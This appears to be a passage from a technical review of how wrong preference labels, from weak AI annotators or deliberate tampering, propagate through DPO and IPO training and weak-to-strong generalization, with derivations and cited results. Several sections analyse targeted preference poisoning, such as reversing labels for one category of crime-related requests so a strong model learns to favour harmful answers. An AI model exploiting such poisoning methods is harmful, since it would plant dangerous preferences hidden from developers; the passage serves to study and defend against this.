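Suppose that other pairs have already taught the model to favour the damp cloth with a margin of 2. (At β = 0.5, the odds of that reply against the empty one have grown about 55-fold since the start of training.) If the label on this pair is correct, its weight is $\sigma(-2)$, or 0.12. If the label is wrong, the margin in the formula is −2 and the weight is 0.88, about seven times as large. At a margin of 4, a correct label has a weight of 0.02 and a wrong one 0.98, so the weight of a wrong label increases as the model more strongly favours the correct reply.

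When labels are correct, this weight helps by concentrating training on the pairs that the model still gets wrong. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without the weight could make the model's output degenerate. But the formula does not distinguish a pair that the model has not yet learned from a pair with a wrong label. *FocalPO* (2025) changes the loss so that the weight peaks near a margin of zero and drops again for pairs that the model ranks firmly against the label. This would reduce the effect of a wrong label once the model has learned the right preference, but it would also reduce the effect of a correct label on a pair that the model still ranks firmly the wrong way.

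The weights for the correct and reversed labels always add up to 1, so reversing a label has a fixed effect on the simple models in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*. In a full language model, the bracketed term changes during training, so the effect changes too.

A method that looks for strong contradictions could catch only some wrong labels. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, consider a detector that is given the true margin $m$ and one label for every pair, with half of the labels reversed. It still misjudges at least $1/(1+e^{|m|})$ of them, or 12% at a margin of 2 and 38% at a margin of 0.5, because people choose the lower-scoring response that often even when nobody has tampered with the labels.

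### Where right and wrong labels balance

Suppose the pool has many pairs so similar that the strong model gives them all the same margin, and the annotator mislabels a share $q$ of them. From here on, $m$ is the margin in favour of the better response. The correct labels push $m$ up with total strength $(1-q)\,\sigma(-m)$, and the wrong ones push it down with total strength $q\,\sigma(m)$.

At the start both weights are 0.5, and the net push is $(1-2q)/2$. With 35% wrong labels that is 0.15 instead of 0.5, so the model sets off in the right direction at 30% of the normal speed. As the margin grows, the correct labels weaken and the wrong ones strengthen, until they cancel:

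$$(1-q)\,\sigma(-m) = q\,\sigma(m) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad m^* = \ln\frac{1-q}{q}$$

For $q = 0.35$, the margin settles at 0.62. At that margin, out of 100 such pairs, the 65 correct labels have a weight of 0.35 each and the 35 wrong ones have a weight of 0.65 each, so each group's weights add up to 22.75. If more than half of the labels are wrong, $m^*$ is negative and the model learns to prefer the worse response.

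At the balance point, $\sigma(m^*) = 1-q$, so the model's implicit preference for the better response equals the share of labels that favour it. A variant called conservative DPO deliberately targets this point by training on the probability that a label is right, as *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) explains.

Without wrong labels, the margin has no balance point. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that if one response always wins, DPO keeps widening the margin until the loser's probability reaches zero, however strong the penalty β. With even 1% of labels wrong, the margin would stop growing at 4.6.

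The derivation assumes that the model cannot distinguish wrongly labelled pairs from the others. A model that can distinguish them could fit each label separately, including the wrong ones. Afzali and colleagues train the strong model on each pair five times, always with the same label. They train only a small set of added parameters (a LoRA adapter of rank 8), which probably limits such memorising but does not rule it out.

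Luo and colleagues measured how much random label errors harm a model trained on them. They reversed some labels at random in 19,852 pairs from UltraFeedback, then trained a Qwen model of 1.5 billion parameters on the pairs with DPO. They used a reward model to compare this model's answers to 2,000 prompts with those of a model trained on the original labels. A win rate of 50% would mean that the errors had not made the answers worse.

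| Labels reversed | Win rate against training on unreversed labels |
|---|---|
| 10% | 45.9 |
| 20% | 41.7 |
| 30% | 34.5 |

Randomly reversing fewer than half of the labels does not change which response the balance point favours, so most of this loss should come from weaker and noisier learning of the right preferences. The balance point may not have mattered much here, because Luo and colleagues set β at 0.01. At that setting, with 20% wrong labels, the two log-ratios would have to differ by about 139 before the pushes from right and wrong labels cancelled. Training probably ended well short of that after two passes over the data, so the slower start is the more likely cause of the loss.

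### The same errors under IPO

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimisation (IPO) to stop the margin from growing without limit. Let $h$ be the difference between the two log-ratios before multiplication by β, so that $m = \beta h$. The IPO loss for one pair is the squared distance from a fixed target:

$$\ell_{\text{IPO}} = \left(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

A wrong label puts the target on the other side of zero, at $-1/(2\beta)$. The value that minimises a sum of squared distances is the average of the targets, so similar pairs with a wrong share $q$ settle at

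$$h^* = (1-q)\,\frac{1}{2\beta} - q\,\frac{1}{2\beta} = (1-2q)\,\frac{1}{2\beta}$$

| Wrong share | DPO margin at balance | IPO gap at balance, as a share of its target |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | no limit | 100% |
| 1% | 4.60 | 98% |
| 10% | 2.20 | 80% |
| 20% | 1.39 | 60% |
| 35% | 0.62 | 30% |
| 50% | 0 | 0% |
| 65% | −0.62 | −30% |

The two columns differ because the gradient from each label depends on the gap differently under DPO and IPO. Under DPO, the gradient from a correct label never quite reaches zero, and the weight of a wrong label cannot exceed 1. Under IPO, the gradient from a correct label is zero when the gap reaches the target and reverses if the gap overshoots. The gradient from a wrong label is proportional to the gap's distance from that label's own target, so it is twice as large at the correct target as at the start, and it has no upper limit. Under both methods, the overall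 direction of training reverses when half the labels are wrong.

Afzali and colleagues trained with both DPO and IPO, and the choice of loss made little difference when the annotator labels were unweighted. Averaged over three datasets, Qwen2.5-14B reached a GRA of 74.8 with DPO and 73.7 with IPO, while OPT-13B reached 57.9 with each.

### Errors that enter during fine-tuning

Before DPO begins in Afzali and colleagues' main experiments, the strong model trains for three passes over the pool on the responses the annotator chose, including its mistaken choices. Rafailov and colleagues recommended fine-tuning on the preferred responses when the model that wrote the pairs is unavailable, so that the reference model resembles that model.

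The fine-tuning loss for a pair is $-\log \pi(y^+ \mid x)$, which does not involve the rejected response, so the harm from a wrong label depends on how bad the chosen response is in itself. If both responses are decent, training on the worse one does little harm. But if the annotator picked instructions for getting into someone's bank account over a refusal, the model is trained on those instructions at full weight, even if the annotator was almost undecided.

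An idealised case shows how the two stages combine. Imagine one type of question with only two kinds of reply, good and bad, and the same wrong share $q$ throughout. Imitation reproduces the proportions in its data, so after fine-tuning the odds of a good reply are $(1-q)/q$. DPO then multiplies these odds by $e^{m^*/\beta}$, which gives

$$\text{final odds} = \left(\frac{1-q}{q}\right)^{1 + 1/\beta}$$

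With 35% wrong labels ($q = 0.35$) and β = 0.5, fine-tuning brings the odds to 1.9 to 1 in favour of the good reply, and DPO raises them to 6.4 to 1, or about 86 good replies in 100. With 65% wrong labels, the odds end at 6.4 to 1 in favour of the bad reply. The same label errors affect both stages, and they push the odds in the same direction each time.

DPO also measures only the change since fine-tuning, so a model can meet the DPO objective and still favour the bad reply. Suppose the fine-tuned model favours the bad reply by 10 to 1. A DPO margin of 0.62 in the right direction improves the odds by a factor of 3.4, but the model still favours the bad reply by almost 3 to 1. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) proves that DPO matches RLHF only under certain conditions, and proposes constraints to ensure that the trained model prefers the response labelled as better. When the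 label is wrong, such constraints would enforce the error more firmly than DPO does.

It is unknown how much damage fine-tuning does in practice. Measuring this would require fine-tuning on human choices and running DPO on the annotator's labels, or the reverse. Afzali and colleagues tried neither combination.

### When the confidence weight lowers the share of wrong labels

CW-DPO's confidence weight, $C = 2(\sigma(\text{score gap}) - 0.5)$, equals $2p - 1$, where $p$ is the probability the annotator assigns to its own choice. A pair with $p = 0.6$ gets a weight of 0.2, and one with $p = 0.95$ gets 0.9.

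The weight scales a pair's pull without changing its direction. If every weight in the pool were cut in half, the right and wrong labels would balance at the same margin as before. What matters is how the weight divides between them. If the wrong labels have an average weight of $\bar C_{\text{wrong}}$ and the right ones $\bar C_{\text{right}}$, the wrong share after weighting is

$$q' = \frac{q\,\bar C_{\text{wrong}}}{q\,\bar C_{\text{wrong}} + (1-q)\,\bar C_{\text{right}}}$$

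This is smaller than $q$ exactly when wrong labels have lower average confidence than right ones. Nobody has published the two averages for this pipeline, but as an illustration, 100 pairs might include 35 with wrong labels at a mean weight of 0.2 and 65 with right labels at a mean weight of 0.5.

| Illustrative case | Total weight, wrong | Total weight, right | Wrong share | DPO margin at balance |
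|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weighting | 35 | 65 | 35% | 0.62 |
| All 35 wrong labels average 0.2 | 7 | 32.5 | 18% | 1.54 |
| 10 of the wrong labels are at 0.9 | 14 | 32.5 | 30% | 0.84 |
| 15 of the wrong labels are at 0.9 | 17.5 | 32.5 | 35% | 0.62 |

Ten confident mistakes remove most of the benefit of weighting, because they supply 9 of the 14 units of weight on wrong labels. Fifteen remove all of it, and with more than fifteen, weighting makes the labels worse than counting every pair equally. If someone reverses the annotator's training labels within one topic, weighting could well make its labels on that topic worse in the same way, because the annotator can be as confident there as it was before the attack.

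Wrong labels carry less weight if the annotator is calibrated, meaning it is right on 60% of the pairs where it is 60% sure, 90% where it is 90% sure, and so on. If it is 60% sure of half the pairs and 90% sure of the other half, a quarter of its labels are wrong, but weights of 0.2 and 0.8 reduce their share of the total weight to 16%. Afzali and colleagues call their weight "well-calibrated", but the reason they give is that it stays between 0 and 1. They do not compare the annotator's confidence on right and wrong labels, so calibration is plausible for their annotators but unconfirmed.

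Tao and Li give some reason to expect it to hold. Their annotator was less certain where the responses differed little in quality, and those are the pairs where mistakes are most likely and least harmful. They also found that the annotator chose the better response in nearly half the cases where it contradicted the human label. If the same is true here, an annotator that disagrees with people on 35% of pairs is wrong on fewer than 35% of them.

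A smaller wrong share may also not be the main reason weighting works. Luo and colleagues' method lowers the weight of pairs whose labels the strong model contradicts. In their test with reversed labels, a reversed pair lost 2.4 to 3.2 times as much weight as a correct one, but the method removed little weight overall. With 30% of labels reversed, it lowered the wrong share by only a point or two, yet the win rate rose from 34.5 to 55.1. A competing method, PLC-DPO, spread its corrections evenly over right and wrong labels and reached 54.0. Both methods also beat ordinary DPO when no labels were reversed. Giving less weight to the pairs that most contradict what the model has learned seems to help whether or not their labels are wrong.

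Something similar could be true of CW-DPO, which down-weights near-ties as well as mistakes. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* puts the same factor, $2p - 1$, inside the DPO loss so that training ignores pairs of equally good responses. It reports significant improvements on data where most labels have only moderate confidence.

### Confident disagreements with people

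Afzali and colleagues show a few pairs on which the annotator and the human label disagree, half with weights below 0.1 and half with weights above 0.9. The low-weight pairs support the method, because it hardly matters which response the model learns to prefer. In one, with a weight of 0.016, a person asks for good Pixar films and both replies suggest some. In another, with a weight of 0.063, both replies help with robbing a bank account.

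The high-weight group is more mixed:

| Prompt | Annotator's choice | Human choice | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting away with not paying taxes | "You can download it from your browser." | A web address, with an assurance that it is safe | 0.9999 |
| Foods that curb the appetite | Salads, whole grains, beans and nuts | Drinking water and exercise | 0.9995 |
| Stings from red ants | Remove the stings and apply a cold compress | Advice for people with sensitive skin | 0.9559 |
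| Tying balloons to a neighbour's dog to make him fly | Get proper training and experience first | "I'm not very good at balloon launchers." | 0.9147 |

In the pairs about food and ant stings, the annotator's choice is arguably better, and a large weight does no harm. The reply about the dog treats the plan as a matter of training, which is a poor lesson for a model that should be harmless. In the tax example, neither reply makes much sense, and the annotator may have learned to reject web addresses. A weight of 0.9999 means that the annotator assigned a 1 in 20,000 chance to the reply the human chose. That pair has about 60 times as much influence on the strong model as the pair about Pixar films.

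Afzali and colleagues cite these examples to support giving confident pairs more weight. The examples do show that a confident disagreement isn't always the annotator's mistake. But four examples can't show how many of the wrong labels in the pool are confident, and judging by the illustrative numbers above, whether weighting helps seems to depend on that count.

### Weighting compared with filtering

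Instead of weighting, a developer could keep only the most confident labels and discard the rest. In the illustrative case with ten confident mistakes, suppose the developer keeps the 30 most confidently labeled pairs, which are those ten and 20 correct ones. A third of the kept labels would be wrong, and each would count in full. With weighting, the wrong labels' share is only slightly lower, at 30%.

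Afzali and colleagues tested filtering on the harmlessness and helpfulness parts of HH-RLHF and on both together. The table gives the strong model's GRA.

| Strong model | Data | All labels | Top 50% | Top 40% | Top 30% | CW-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | Harmless | 67.4 | 67.9 | 70.5 | 72.3 | 72.9 |
| OPT-1.3B | Helpful | 66.8 | 68.0 | 66.3 | 70.1 | 72.7 |
| OPT-1.3B | Both | 65.9 | 67.5 | 68.2 | 67.7 | 69.9 |
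| Qwen2.5-7B | Harmless | 66.9 | 68.4 | 69.1 | 70.6 | 72.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Helpful | 52.3 | 55.2 | 60.2 | 58.7 | 70.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Both | 63.2 | 68.4 | 70.4 | 71.3 | 75.2 |

Training on only the most confident 30% of labels beats using all of them in every row, by 4.7 points on average. This comparison is better evidence for the value of confidence than CW-DPO against WS-DPO, because the annotator is the same throughout. It does not show whether the confident labels help because fewer of them are wrong or because they belong to clearer pairs.

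CW-DPO has the highest score in every row, and the developer does not have to choose a cut-off, which would differ between datasets. But its lead over filtering is less certain than it looks, because the scores of models trained on human labels differ between experiments. On the combined data, OPT-1.3B trained on human labels scored 64.4 in the filtering experiment and 71.5 in another, which includes the same CW-DPO scores as the table. The corresponding scores for Qwen2.5-7B were 61.8 and 71.1. Compared with training on human labels in the same experiment, filtering to the top 30% gains 3.3 points for OPT and 9.5 for Qwen, while CW-DPO loses 1.6 for OPT and gains 4.1 for Qwen. If some unreported difference between the experiments raised all the scores in one of them, filtering could be as good as weighting or better.

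Afzali and colleagues also used the Qwen models to compare four formulas for the weight. The last column shows the average GRA over the same three datasets.

| Weight | At a score gap of 0.1 | At a gap of 1 | At a gap of 5 | Mean GRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2(\sigma(\text{gap}) - 0.5)$ | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.99 | 72.7 |
| $\sigma(\text{gap})$ | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.99 | 69.4 |
| gap, up to 1 | 0.10 | 1 | 1 | 68.4 |
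| 0.2 × gap, up to 1 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 1 | 70.1 |

The second formula never goes below 0.5, so a label still gets half weight when the annotator is undecided. In the first illustrative case, it would lower the wrong share from 35% to only 30%, compared with 18% for the standard formula. The third formula gives full weight to any gap of 1 or more, although at a gap of 1 the annotator still assigns a 27% chance to the human label going the other way. The two highest-scoring formulas give little weight to small gaps and nearly full weight only to large ones. The differences among the lower three are small, given that they come from single training runs.

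The second formula's results also cast doubt on comparisons across the experiments. The formula gives every pair a weight between 0.5 and 1, which is close to no weighting, yet Qwen2.5-7B scores 67.8 with it on the helpfulness data and only 52.3 with unweighted labels in the filtering experiment. Such a small change in weighting is unlikely to explain a 15-point gap. The 3.3-point difference between the first and second formulas is probably a better estimate of how much it helps to discount uncertain labels heavily.

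## Why some annotator errors average out and others are learned

Based on where DPO's margin settles, an annotator that contradicts people on 35% of pairs should do limited harm, but this calculation doesn't cover errors that follow a pattern the model can learn. Kusaka and colleagues reversed only 5% of the labels in such a pattern, and the model's answers became much longer.

The harm a wrong label does seems to depend on whether the strong model can learn the pattern behind the error and on how much worse the wrongly preferred response is. An annotator's ordinary mistakes tend to favor responses that are only slightly worse, even where the strong model learns to copy those mistakes.

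### Early tests of whether a large model copies a small one's mistakes

The first large study of this question came from OpenAI. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, wanted to know how people could supervise models more capable than themselves, and used a small model as a stand-in for the people. They fine-tuned the small model (the supervisor) on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a larger model (the student) on the results. They also trained the larger model on correct labels, to see how well it could have done. Their main measure is the performance gap recovered:

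$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{student with correct labels} - \text{supervisor}}$$

A student that merely copied its supervisor would score 0, and one that did as well as with correct labels would score 100%.

All the models belonged to the GPT-4 family. On 22 language classification tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On the task closest to this pipeline, predicting which ChatGPT answers people preferred, students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%.

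The students copied some of the supervisor's mistakes. They agreed with the supervisor more often than it was right, which can only happen if they share some of its errors. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy on the preference task often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. Stopping at the peak would have raised the gap recovered by about 5 percentage points, but finding the peak requires correct labels. Adding a loss term that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions reduced the copying. On the language tasks, with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, although they have more capacity to fit arbitrary labels.

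Burns and colleagues then tested whether the pattern of mistakes matters separately from their number. They took the internal features that one GPT-4-family model computes for a set of science questions and trained simple linear classifiers on them. The student could use every feature, while the supervisors could use only the first 10, 30, 100, 300 or 1,000. The student could therefore reproduce any supervisor, and it ended up little more accurate than they were. When the researchers instead flipped correct labels at random until the labels were only as accurate as those supervisors, the student became much more accurate than its labels.

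In a third version, they randomly flipped some of the 300-feature supervisor's labels. The student was about as accurate as the supervisor had been before the flips, because it averaged out the random errors but still learned the supervisor's own.

Burns and colleagues saw similar differences when they fine-tuned whole language models. They started from correct labels and reversed the same number each time, choosing them at random, from the longest or shortest prompts, or from the examples that a well-trained model found hardest or easiest. The share of the gap that students recovered varied widely. Students learned the longest-prompt errors much faster than a real supervisor's errors, while with random reversals they often kept improving throughout training. In another test, the supervisor's answer was written into every prompt, so that copying it took no skill. The average gap recovered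 fell from about 20% to 0.2%.

### What the annotator and people disagree about

Tao and Li found that random errors did more harm than a weak annotator's errors, whereas random errors seemed to be the harmless kind in the preceding experiments. Their OPT-125M annotator matched the human label on 60.6% of the pool, and they trained OPT-1.3B separately on the matching pairs, on the contradicting pairs and on all of them. For comparison, they reversed a random 39.4% of the human labels and trained on the same three selections. The table gives the average gold reward of the trained model's answers. The model scored about 2.2 before any fine-tuning and 4.63 when trained on unaltered human labels.

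| Pairs used for training | Annotator's labels | Human labels, 39.4% reversed at random |
|---|---|---|
| All | 4.84 | 3.91 |
| Only those matching the human label | 4.78 | 4.57 |
| Only those contradicting it | 4.01 | 1.53 |

Both columns contain the same share of contradictions, but the random reversals lowered performance by 0.7 points, while the annotator's contradictions did not lower it. A model trained only on pairs where the annotator contradicted people still improved by 1.8 points over its starting point, whereas one trained only on random reversals got worse. Part of that 1.8-point gain may come from the fine-tuning stage, since most of the replies the annotator chose are decent in themselves.

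The annotator's disagreements with the human labels did less harm than random reversals would have, because they fell mostly on close calls. When the annotator agreed with the human label, the response it preferred had a gold reward 2.27 points higher on average than the other response. When it disagreed, its preferred response was only 0.36 points lower on average. Across the whole pool, its preferred response led by 1.23 points, about 80% of the lead under human labels. Random reversals at the same rate would leave only about 21% of that lead, because they would affect clear cases as often as close ones.

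GPT-4's answers also suggest that these pairs were close. For each pair in a sample, Tao and Li asked it ten times which response was better and recorded how often it gave its more common answer. It did so 84% of the time for matching pairs and 66% for contradicting ones. Ten coin tosses would give 62% on average, so GPT-4 was not far from guessing on the contradicting pairs.

Tao and Li draw a stronger conclusion, that the weak model can surpass human judgement. In 44.3% of the cases where the annotator contradicted the human label, the gold reward model scored the annotator's choice higher. In one example, both replies explain how a pacemaker helps the heart. The annotator preferred the longer reply, which scored 11.99, and the human labeller preferred the shorter, which scored 11.76. The human label may well be the poorer one in some of these cases. But a judge choosing at random would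 side with the annotator half the time, so near-ties would produce roughly the same figure. The gold model could also share some of the annotator's preferences, such as for longer answers.

The two studies are easier to reconcile because they measured different things. Burns and colleagues counted every mismatch with the reference label as an error, whereas Tao and Li scored the text that the trained model wrote. A strong model could copy most of its annotator's labels on near-ties and so recover little of the performance gap by Burns and colleagues' measure, yet lose nothing by Tao and Li's.

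The amount of data matters too. With 39.4% of labels reversed at random, Tao and Li's pool of about 50,000 pairs is equivalent to at most about 2,200 correctly labeled ones, by the same formula that applies to the annotator's training. The strong model may have had too few labels to average out that much noise.

In medical imaging, too, a model's errors can do more or less harm than random errors at the same rate. *From Theory to Decision Rule* (2026) trained some classifiers on a vision-language model's labels and others on correct labels with the same share flipped at random. It compared their AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a positive image above a negative one. On images of lymph-node tissue, where 27.2% of labels were wrong, AUC was 0.09 to 0.11 lower with the model's errors than with random flips. On chest X-rays, where 28.3% were wrong, it was 0.027 to 0.044 higher.

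### Which part of an error reaches the student

Theoretical work describes what a student inherits when its supervisor's errors have structure. In *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024) proved when a student must outperform its supervisor. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) derived exactly which part of a supervisor's error passes to the student.

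Suppose each label is a number, such as how strongly people prefer the first response in a pair to the second. Let $f(x)$ be the correct number for a pair $x$, and let the supervisor give $g(x) = f(x) + e(x)$, where $e$ is its error. For any function $h$, let $\|h\|^2$ be the average of $h(x)^2$ over all pairs, so the supervisor's mean squared error is $\|e\|^2$.

The student can only produce weighted sums of a fixed set of features, and these sums form a subspace $S$ of the space of all functions. With plenty of labels and a squared loss, it learns the function in $S$ closest to $g$, which is the projection of $g$ onto $S$, written $Pg$. The remainder, $Qg = g - Pg$, is perpendicular to every function in $S$, much as a vertical pole is perpendicular to every line on flat ground.

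Since $g = f + e$, the student learns $Pg = Pf + Pe$, and it misses the truth by

$$Pg - f = Pe - Qf$$

One of these terms lies inside $S$ and the other is perpendicular to it, so their squared sizes add up by Pythagoras' theorem. The same holds for the two parts of the supervisor's error:

$$\text{student's risk} = \|Qf\|^2 + \|Pe\|^2, \qquad \text{supervisor's risk} = \|Pe\|^2 + \|Qe\|^2$$

The term $\|Qf\|^2$ measures the part of the truth that the student cannot represent, and it would remain even with perfect labels. The term $\|Pe\|^2$ measures the part of the supervisor's error that the student can represent, and the student copies all of that part. The student cannot represent the rest of the error, $Qe$, so it does not learn it. The student is therefore more accurate than its supervisor exactly when $\|Qe\|^2$ is larger than $\|Qf\|^2$.

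Li and Cai illustrate this with two cases in which the supervisors have the same total error and the part of the truth that the student cannot represent has size 2.

| Supervisor's error inside $S$ | Supervisor's error outside $S$ | Supervisor's risk | Student's risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 5 | 2 + 4 = 6 |

Training on the supervisor's labels reduces the risk from 5 to 3 if most of the error lies outside the subspace, but the student does worse than the supervisor if most of it lies inside. More generally, Li and Cai prove that for a given supervisor risk, the student's risk can fall anywhere between $\|Qf\|^2$ and $\|Qf\|^2 + \|e\|^2$. In one of their simulations, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when errors pointed equally in all directions, and 0.34 when they had structure. An annotator's disagreement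 rate may therefore be a poor guide to what the strong model will learn from that annotator's labels.

Charikar and colleagues had earlier studied the case where the student can represent the truth, so $Qf = 0$. The student's gain over its supervisor is then $\|Qe\|^2$. Because $g - Pg = Qe$, this gain equals the mean squared difference between the student's final answers and the labels it trained on, which Charikar and colleagues call the misfit.

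Their proof applies to any convex set of functions, not only subspaces, and shows that the student improves on the supervisor by at least its misfit. A set is convex if it contains every weighted average of its members. The supervisor's function, the student's function and the truth form a triangle. The student's function is the closest point in the set to the supervisor's, and the truth is also in the set, so the angle at the student's corner is at least 90 degrees. The squared distance from supervisor to truth is therefore at least the squared distance from student to truth plus the misfit, which is the squared distance from student to supervisor. If the student can only approximate the truth, or trains on a limited number of labels, the inequality holds up to error terms that shrink as the features improve and the number of labels grows. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization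 Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extended the result to other losses, including the cross-entropy loss used to train classifiers.

Charikar and colleagues attribute a larger model's ability to filter out errors to better features. Pretraining gives the strong model a representation in which the true task is a simple function, and mistakes that arise from the weak model's cruder features need not be simple in that representation. This would fit Burns and colleagues' finding that larger students copied fewer mistakes. A larger model's ability to represent more functions would not explain the advantage by itself, because a student with no restriction on the functions it could learn would reproduce its supervisor exactly.

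The number of labels can also limit what the student learns. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) studies linear models in which the teacher and student share the same features and training rule. A student that sees $m$ labelled examples can only learn within an $m$-dimensional subspace. With too few examples, it misses much of the true relationship. In many of the paper's cases, too many examples let it learn the teacher's noise, so it beats the teacher only with an intermediate number. When the student's number of features limits it more than the number of labels does, more labels help. If something like this holds for language models, using one annotator to label ever more pairs, as Afzali and colleagues suggest, could transfer the annotator's systematic errors more completely with each batch.

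### Why a consistent false preference gets through

The same algebra shows how a few reversed labels can mislead a model that tolerates many. If the correct label is +1 when the first response is better and −1 when the second is, a wrong label is off by 2 and has a squared error of 4.

Suppose one supervisor reverses 35% of its labels in a way the student cannot predict, giving a mean squared error of 0.35 × 4 = 1.4. These reversals only weaken what the student learns, here to $0.3f$, so the sign is always right. A second supervisor reverses every label in one category, which makes up 5% of the pairs, and labels everything else correctly. Its mean squared error is only 0.05 × 4 = 0.2, but if the student can recognise the category, it copies the whole error and gets every pair in the category wrong.

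| Supervisor | Wrong labels | Supervisor's squared error | Student's squared error | Pairs on which the student prefers the worse response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable reversals | 35% | 1.4 | 0.49 | None |
| One category reversed | 5% | 0.2 | 0.2 | 5% |

The numbers are illustrative and assume unlimited data, but they show that average error is no better a measure of danger than the share of wrong labels. The second supervisor's student has the lower squared error, yet it is the only one that has learned a false preference. If the category consists of requests for help with crimes, that preference could be dangerous despite the low average error.

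A rule such as "prefer the harmful answer" should be easy for a strong model to represent. Pretrained models can usually tell a refusal from an explanation of how to break into a bank account, so the rule only requires the model to prefer the opposite side of a distinction it already makes. Nearly all of the resulting error would then lie inside the subspace. This is consistent with Burns and colleagues' tests, in which models quickly learned longest-prompt errors, since prompt length is also easy to recognise. But it remains an inference from Li and Cai's linear theory, which did not involve training language models, and from Burns and colleagues' classification tasks, which did not include planted harmful preferences.

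In this pipeline, people label the data that trains the weak annotator, and the annotator labels the data that trains the strong model. An error in the human labels therefore reaches the strong model only if both models learn it. Scattered human mistakes mostly average out when the annotator is trained. A consistent false rule survives if the annotator can express it, and a rule simple enough for a model with 125 million parameters is probably simple enough for one with 14 billion. The annotator's own errors enter only when the strong model is trained, so the strong model may filter out some of them.

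The strong model's existing tendencies could also affect which errors it learns. *SIMIT* (2026), which studies models that train on their own judgements of images, argues that two sources of labels with equal error rates can have different effects. It argues that errors unrelated to the input leave the best solution unchanged up to a substantial error rate, while errors that match the model's existing mistakes reinforce them. A pretrained model that has not yet learned to refuse may already tend to answer dangerous questions. Labels that favour such answers would then reinforce that tendency, and the model would probably learn from them more easily than from labels that favour, say, wrong arithmetic.

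Correct labels can also produce a structured error if few of them are for pairs from one group. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) analyses this case with similar linear models.

### Why unlabelled data cannot show whether a supervisor helps

A developer can measure the misfit without any correct labels, by comparing the trained student's answers with the labels it trained on. Charikar and colleagues suggest using it to choose between weak supervisors, and it would be convenient if it also revealed whether the student had improved on its annotator. But the misfit equals the gain only when the student can represent the truth. Without that assumption, the gain for a projection is

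$$\text{gain} = \|Qg\|^2 - 2\,\langle f, Qg\rangle$$

The first term is the misfit. The second contains $\langle f, Qg\rangle$, the average product of the truth $f$ and $Qg$, the part of the supervisor's labels that the student dropped. Measuring it requires some knowledge of $f$, which unlabelled data does not provide.

Li and Cai prove this with two hypothetical cases. In both, every example has three independent features, $u$, $z$ and $v$, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. The student can use $u$ and $z$ but not $v$. The supervisor's labels are $g = 2u + z + v$, so the student learns $2u + z$ and the misfit is 1. The truth is $\tfrac12 u + v$ in the first case and $-\tfrac12 u - v$ in the second.

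| | Truth is $\tfrac12 u + v$ | Truth is $-\tfrac12 u - v$ |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's squared error | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student's squared error | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Student's gain | −1 | +3 |

If the truth is $\tfrac12 u + v$, the supervisor was right about $v$, and the student lost accuracy by dropping it. If the sign of $v$ is reversed, the supervisor was wrong about $v$, and dropping it helped. The examples, the supervisor's labels and the student's answers are identical in both cases. Any procedure a developer applies to them will therefore, in at least one of the cases, be wrong at least half the time about whether dropping $v$ helped, even with unlimited unlabelled data and any number of trial students.

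Adding a second supervisor does not solve the problem. Li and Cai's full example includes one whose labels are $-2u + z - v$. In one world, its student gains 3 and the first supervisor's student loses 1. In the other world, the results are reversed. The best way to combine the two supervisors gives the first a weight of 5/8 in one world and 3/8 in the other. The supervisors disagree in the same way in both worlds, so we cannot use their disagreements to choose the weights.

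When a strong model trained on preference labels disagrees with its annotator, it may have corrected a mistake or failed to learn something true. Agreement is just as ambiguous, because a strong model that has learned a poisoned rule will agree with the poisoned annotator. To tell these cases apart, the developer needs some trusted labels or an assumption about the truth that the data cannot confirm.

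### How far the theory applies to language models

These exact formulas hold for squared loss and for students whose predictions are linear in their training labels, and all of Li and Cai's experiments use synthetic data. It is therefore unclear whether accuracy and usefulness diverge this much in practice. A language model trained with DPO has a logistic loss, and its internal features change as it learns, so it does not project the annotator's labels onto a fixed subspace. Mulgund and Pabbaraju's extension to cross-entropy addresses the difference in loss, but its main result still requires a convex set of functions, and the set of functions a neural network can produce is generally not convex.

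Even for linear students, a supervisor's errors do not always divide cleanly into those the student copies and those it filters out. Regularisation, which keeps a model's parameters small, also pulls its answers towards zero. Li and Cai give the example of a student that learns half of each label. If the truth is 1, correct labels lead it to answer ½, while a supervisor's exaggerated labels of 2 lead it to the right answer. Incorrect labels can therefore produce a better student than correct ones by offsetting a fault in the training method. A similar effect might contribute to the good results with weak annotators, though it would be hard to separate from the other explanations.

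Tao and Li made one attempt to test whether a strong model imitates its annotator in this pipeline. For each test prompt, they scored how closely each model's answer resembled the one that people had preferred, then compared these scores across models. The scores of the model trained on the annotator's labels correlated more strongly with those of the model trained on human labels ($R^2$ = 0.58) than with the annotator's own ($R^2$ = 0.49). Tao and Li conclude that the strong model does more than imitate its annotator. But the two trained models had the same size and pretraining, and the annotator was much smaller, so the trained models would probably resemble each other more whatever labels they had received. A more direct test would count how often the strong model repeats the annotator's mistakes on new pairs, separately for near-ties and clear cases.

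## When the human labels over-represent one kind of preference

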